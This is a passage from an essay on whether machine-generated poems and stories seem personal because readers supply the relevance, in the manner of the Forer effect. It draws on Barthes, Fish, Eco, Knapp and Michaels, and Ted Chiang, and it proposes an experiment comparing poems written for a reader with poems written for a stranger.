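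No published experiment appears to have tested for projected relevance by giving people machine-made poems or songs based on a stranger's life. In *NoRe* (2025), 15 people who kept journals heard AI-generated music based on their own entries. The researchers compared four ways of instructing the model, but they didn't compare music based on a listener's own entries with music based on someone else's. *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026) describes deaf and hard-of-hearing people who made songs with AI from their own experiences and came to accept themselves more. The researchers credit the change mainly to the participants' own efforts at interpretation. They may be right, but giving participants songs about a stranger as well would have shown how much the change depended on the lyrics being about their own lives.

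A larger experiment on stories, *Perfectly to a Tee* (2024), had 174 crowdworkers and 172 students read either a personalized story from a language model or a human-written story that wasn't personalized. On average, the model's stories prompted more reflection and weakened negative thoughts more. But the stories differed in author as well as tailoring, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

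The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could ask people about their lives, wait a few weeks, and have a model write a poem for each person. Each person would rate their own poem, one written for a random stranger, a stock poem and an unrelated one, with the "for you" label assigned at random. Afterwards they would try to pick out their own. If people rated their own poem an average of 0.6 points higher than the stranger's, as in the invented example, and that gap had a standard deviation of 2 between people, about 90 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

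Researchers should also vary how much detail the poems contain. If the memory-match formula is roughly right, a poem about loss in general that was written for a stranger should feel nearly as relevant to readers as one written for them, and the gap should widen as the model adds the hospital, the month and the brown suitcase. If strangers' poems still felt relevant with these details, readers would have to be much better at adapting other people's lives to their own than the formula assumes.

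## Whether it follows that the audience makes the meaning

Suppose someone ran that experiment and found that strangers' poems felt nearly as relevant to people as their own. Critics of machine art and its admirers would probably both cite the result, since both use a version of this argument:

1. The work is generic, so it would suit almost anyone.
2. Some people find it personal.
3. Therefore its relevance comes from them and not from the work.
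4. Therefore the work means nothing by itself.

Admirers end with a different line, that the work means as much as any other, because readers supply the meaning of those too.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The first premise is true of only some machine-made works. Repetitive stories don't necessarily suit everyone, and a poem based on one person's diary may suit nobody else. The second premise is easier to establish, because people can say whether they find a work personal.

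The third line is too strong. If a hundred people read the same haiku about loss, any differences in how relevant it feels must come from the people and their circumstances. But if one woman reads a hundred poems in an afternoon, most of the differences come from the poems. If a researcher varies only the reader or only the text, whichever one varies will look like the source of relevance. The haiku's relevance to the woman clearing out her mother's house depended on both her own memories and its mention of loss. The two premises support only the narrower conclusion that the haiku felt personal to her without containing any information about her.

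The fourth line contradicts the explanation it comes from, because a sentence has to mean something before it can apply to anyone. The woman connects the last line with her mother because she knows what "loss" means. If the haiku had been in a language she couldn't read, it wouldn't have reminded her of her mother.

A sentence can also fit everyone and still matter a great deal. Nearly everybody would accept "you will die," so a person's agreement with it reveals almost nothing about them, but it is one of the more important things anyone can tell you.

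The admirers' conclusion doesn't follow either. Even if readers supplied most of what they found in a work, some works could still give them more to find than others. The students in Turpin's study thought untitled museum works were more profound than random pictures with impressive titles. And even a parking ticket has a clear meaning, so having a meaning isn't enough to make a text valuable.

### Relevant to me, about me, made for me

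The argument seems stronger than it is partly because "personal" can mean several things. A work is relevant to me if I can connect it to my life, about me if it refers to me, and made for me if its maker had me in mind. A news report about a flood upstream may be relevant to a man who lives by the river, though it doesn't mention him. A hostile biography is about its subject, but the biographer didn't write it for him.

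Eco (2007) separates the Model Reader, whom a story presupposes, from the empirical reader, who is anyone who reads it. He tells of a childhood friend who complained that Eco had used the sad story of the friend's uncle and aunt in the novel *Foucault's Pendulum*. Eco had based the episode on his own relatives and hadn't known that his friend had an uncle and aunt. The friend was right to find the story relevant, but wrong to think that it was about his family and that Eco must have had information about them.

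Critics of machine art can make the opposite mistake. Showing that a model had no information about the woman with the haiku proves that it didn't write the poem for her, but the poem may still be relevant to her.

### Barthes, Fish and Eco on the reader

Literary theorists argued about how much of a text's meaning comes from the reader long before language models existed. In *The Death of the Author* (1967), Barthes quotes a sentence about womanhood from a Balzac story and asks who is speaking. It could be the story's hero, Balzac or the received wisdom of the time, and Barthes says we can never know. He describes a text as "a tissue of citations" that comes together in the reader. He thinks critics who explain a text by its author close off its other possible meanings.

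This seems to support the Forer argument, but Barthes adds that his reader is "without history, without biography, without psychology." The woman with the haiku has all three, and they are why the poem moves her. Barthes is describing a role that any reader fills, not a person who feels that a poem is about her mother.

The essay *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* connects language models with theories that the audience makes the meaning. A model resembles Barthes's writer, who can only combine existing kinds of writing. But Barthes thought this was true of every writer, including Balzac, so the resemblance can't show that machine writing is emptier than human writing.

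*A Summary and Analysis of Roland Barthes' 'The Death of the Author'* (Interesting Literature, 2021) makes the obvious objection to Barthes that we don't have to choose between author and reader. We can try to understand what the young Keats meant and still find something in his poems that he didn't foresee. Barthes could reply that he only wanted to stop the author's intention from settling what a text means. That position is reasonable, but it is milder than his title and leaves the author's intention as one source of meaning.

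Fish argued that groups of readers, which he called interpretive communities, make a text's meaning. Members of a community have learned the same ways of reading, so they tend to find the same things in a text. This explains why readers often agree, even though Fish denied that the meaning was already in the words. It also rules out the idea that a poem means whatever each person likes.

Fish's students easily turned the surname Thorne into a Christian symbol but struggled with Hayes. This is a difficulty for Fish because they applied the same rules to both names, so the names must have made some difference. Fish could answer that Thorne suggests a crown of thorns only to people who know English and the Gospels, so the community is responsible for that too. The answer works, but it applies to every sentence in English and doesn't explain anything specific to generic poems. It also doesn't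 explain the woman's response, because no community taught her that the stones in the haiku are the rooms of her mother's house.

Eco thought readers of his 1962 book on open works had taken its idea too far. In *Interpretation and history*, he explains that the free reading he defended was "elicited by (and aiming at interpreting) a work." *Interpretation and Overinterpretation* (Eco, 1990) adds the intention of the text to the intentions of author and reader.

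A reader guesses what the whole text is doing and then checks the guess against the rest of the words. Eco cites an old joke that a text is a picnic where the author brings the words and the readers bring the sense. Even then, he says, readers can't ignore the words. He thinks we can recognize a bad reading even when we can't say which good reading is best. The haiku could be about a death or a divorce, but someone who reads it as a celebration of a lottery win has to explain why it ends with loss.

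The American philosopher Richard Rorty objected that a text has no intention of its own to discover, and that people only ever use texts for their various purposes. His objection mostly doesn't affect Eco's test, because comparing a reading with the rest of the text doesn't require the text to intend anything. But the test is weak for short, general works. The haiku has only thirteen words, so little in it could contradict a reading, whereas a novel has several hundred pages and is more likely to contradict a bad one.

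### Words on a beach

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took a much harder line in their 1982 essay "Against Theory." Siraganian recounts their best-known example in *Against Theory, now with bots!* Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza. The walker can suppose either that some agent, perhaps a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, meant the words, or that the marks are an accident. Knapp and Michaels say that if the marks are an accident, they only resemble language and have no meaning.

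This rests on their view that an author's intention and a text's meaning "are simply identical," as *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory* puts it. If they are right, an audience can't supply the meaning of an unintended poem, because there is no poem to interpret. Fish came to agree. In 2005 he imagined a rock that seems to have the word "help" carved into it, and argued that anyone who learns that erosion made the marks will stop trying to interpret them.

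The critic Toril Moi finds this hard to believe. The walker recognizes the words at once, and Moi asks how anyone could then see them as mere marks. Siraganian replies that a person who reads the marks has already treated them as intentional, whatever that person claims to be doing. Someone can still admire the marks as a natural curiosity, but admiring them in this way is different from reading them.

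Moi's argument seems stronger. A walker who knows that the sea made the marks can still understand the word "slumber" in them, because its meaning in English doesn't depend on these particular marks. Her only mistake would be to think that somebody was telling her about a slumber. Knapp and Michaels reject this distinction between what words mean and what someone means by them, but without it, it is hard to say what the walker understood before she learned how the marks got there.

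Knapp and Michaels left open whether their conclusion applied to machines, writing that "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions." Siraganian thinks the answer still seems to be no. But even if a language model has no intentions, it differs from a wave. The sea's poem would match Wordsworth's by coincidence, while a model writes about loss as it does because people wrote about their own losses in its training text. *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* (Bunz, 2026) argues that the meaning models calculate can look like ours on the surface but has a fundamentally different place in the world. According to the post *Do LLMs normalise or idealise*, the literary scholar Ryan Heuser rejects the claim that text without an author's intention is meaningless. The post calls the concern with authors' intentions outdated, which may be true but doesn't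 show that the concern is mistaken.

The dispute could have legal consequences. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover used theories like Fish's early one to argue that American free speech law should protect what computers produce, because the people who receive it find it meaningful and useful. Siraganian objects that this argument would also protect a program that printed random words from dead languages nobody can read, if the average person found the experience valuable. Her example shows that people can value something without understanding it, so its value to them can't be the same as its meaning.

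### Choices, communication and the person who writes the prompt

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) says in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* that art results from a great many choices. Someone who writes a ten-thousand-word story makes roughly ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The model has to fill in the rest. It can average the choices other writers have made, which Chiang thinks produces bland text, or imitate one writer, which produces derivative text.

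Chiang also argues that language requires an intention to communicate. A dog can communicate that it is happy to see you without words. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you," but in Chiang's view it isn't happy and isn't trying to tell you anything.

The two arguments can give different results. Chiang accepts that the film director Bennett Miller made art with an image generator, because Miller revised his prompts repeatedly and generated more than a hundred thousand images to get twenty for an exhibition. Choosing one image in 5,000 takes log2(5,000), or about 12 bits of information, the same as choosing one word from a vocabulary of 5,000. By that count, the final selection added little, and most of Miller's choices must have gone into the prompts and revisions. But Chiang also warns against judging choices by their scale, and a single choice of image can matter more than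 a paragraph of instructions.

In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, Wong (2024) replied that AI art is real, though not revolutionary. *LLMs and Literature*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and puts most of the value of writing in its effect on readers. It argues that good writing makes people think or feel, and that a sunset can move us though nobody intended it. It does agree with critics that a machine's essay doesn't gain literary value merely because we can't tell it from a human one.

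A sunset has value without communicating, but it doesn't help much to explain meaning, because people don't usually ask what a sunset means. Chiang could accept that a machine's poem may be as beautiful as a sunset and still deny that it communicates anything. Readers may care about whether a work communicates as well as about its beauty. People who know that Sylvia Plath killed herself about a month after *The Bell Jar* came out in Britain read her novel about depression differently.

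A commenter on the post gave more of the credit to the person writing the prompt, arguing that a clever prompt keeps a model's output interesting for only a few times the prompt's length and that the model adds no originality of its own. The post's writer thought that better models and repeated revision could overcome this. The commenter then gave Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, a short request for a fantasy romance and told it to choose its own influences. The commenter read the whole story, about 9,500 words, and thought it was better than most amateur fan fiction, despite some weak similes and a love interest with clichéd ink-stained fingers. This is one reader's opinion of one story, but it is some evidence against giving the prompter all the credit.

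Chiang was no more optimistic about machine help in 2025, when he said in the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* that a writer's medium is sentences and that he couldn't picture a technology that gives writers greater control over them. Even if he is right about writing, a reader can still be moved by a text whose maker had very little control over it.

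### Proverbs, hymns and love songs

To be consistent, people who dismiss machine verse as generic would also have to dismiss a good deal of older work. "Many hands make light work" and "too many cooks spoil the broth" together cover almost any result of working in a group, much like a double-headed Barnum statement. The line "I once was lost, but now am found," from "Amazing Grace," suits anyone who thinks their life has changed for the better. Most love songs leave out nearly everything about the person they address.

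One reply is that these works are general because they express experiences people share. Mourners may value a hymn because everyone in the church is singing it, and because the family sang it at the last funeral. A haiku that a chatbot writes for one woman has no such history. But if a congregation sang a machine-made hymn for fifty years, its members would have the same kind of memories of it. The reply therefore explains why people value old generic works, but it does not show that new ones must lack value.

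Human artists use stock material too. *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* discusses the folklorist Albert Lord, who studied singers of oral epics. They composed long poems as they performed, using phrases and scenes from earlier singers. The essay also describes the scholar Leif Weatherby's criticism of humanists who overlook the large systems, such as language, that produce culture. On this view, human and machine poets both draw on a common stock. But the singers chose from it to suit the audience in front of them, which a model can't do when it is asked for "a deep poem" and given no information about its audience.

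Chiang replies that meaning depends on who is speaking. "I'm sorry" is an unoriginal sentence, but a sincere apology still matters. A child's fan letter may look like countless others, but the athlete who receives it values it because the child meant it. After a public backlash, Google withdrew a commercial for its Gemini model that showed a father using it to write his daughter's fan letter.

This works well for apologies and letters, but less well for songs. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" when she was leaving a professional partnership with the singer Porter Wagoner, and many listeners think it's about a romance. They can love the song without knowing what she meant. Proverbs usually have no known author, though a grandmother who quotes one still means something by it.

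Chiang's own example of greeting cards suggests that the sender can matter more than the writer. People who receive a card with a printed verse know that the sender didn't write it, but it matters to them that someone chose the card and sent it. A man could send his sister a machine-made poem in the same spirit. Pretending that he had written it would be dishonest, but Chiang says the same about copying out a printed verse by hand.

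Another reply is that good hymns and proverbs are well made. Wimsatt and Beardsley, in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), compare judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine: "One demands that it work." "Still waters run deep" makes its point in four words, with an image that people remember. "Quiet people may have complicated thoughts" would fit the same people but is much less memorable. Chiang similarly doubts that a thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that meant the same.

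Craft is the best reason for preferring one generic work to another, but it is no reason to reject all machine verse. Power argues in a doctoral thesis that technical features can't reliably separate human poems from machine-made ones, and that the only difference is intention. If so, critics who care about craft have to judge a machine's poem on its wording, as they would a human's. Many machine poems will fail because they are dull or clumsy, not because they could apply to anyone. The haiku may be one of them, since its river and stones are easy to replace. The comparison with hymns therefore rebuts one argument against machine verse without showing that any particular machine poem is good.

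### What an audience's agreement can show

Forer concluded that agreement is worthless as evidence when people would have agreed anyway. His conclusion also applies to people who say that a machine understood them.

The poet Lillian-Yvonne Bertram, who made a collection of poems with a language model, says in Reason's *'AI Bullshit' Makes Poets Mad* that the responses made you feel as though "the machine had read your horoscope or your diary." Only the diary contains real information about one person, but a reader couldn't tell from that feeling which of the two the responses were more like.

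Collecting many such reports doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model's general remarks happen to fit one user in a thousand uncannily well. If the model had a million users, a thousand of them would sincerely report this, even if the model understood none of them.

None of this proves that the machine lacks understanding. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence that the room is at 20 degrees, but the room may be. Finding out whether a model understands a user would take a test it could fail, such as whether its output includes statements about her that she can confirm and that would be wrong about other people. The same goes for human poets. A reader who writes to a poet that "you must have known my father" hasn't shown that the poet knew him, or even that the poet understands fathers. We may have other reasons to think the poet understands fathers, such as the poet's experience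 with their own.

Forer's conclusion also doesn't discredit the reader's experience. His students were wrong about the test, but most of them probably did doubt their decisions at times, as the sketch claimed. Likewise, the woman with the haiku is right that it reminds her of her mother, and she might learn something from it. If the haiku leads her to suspect that she is angry with her mother as well as sad, she can check that against her memories, whoever or whatever wrote the poem.
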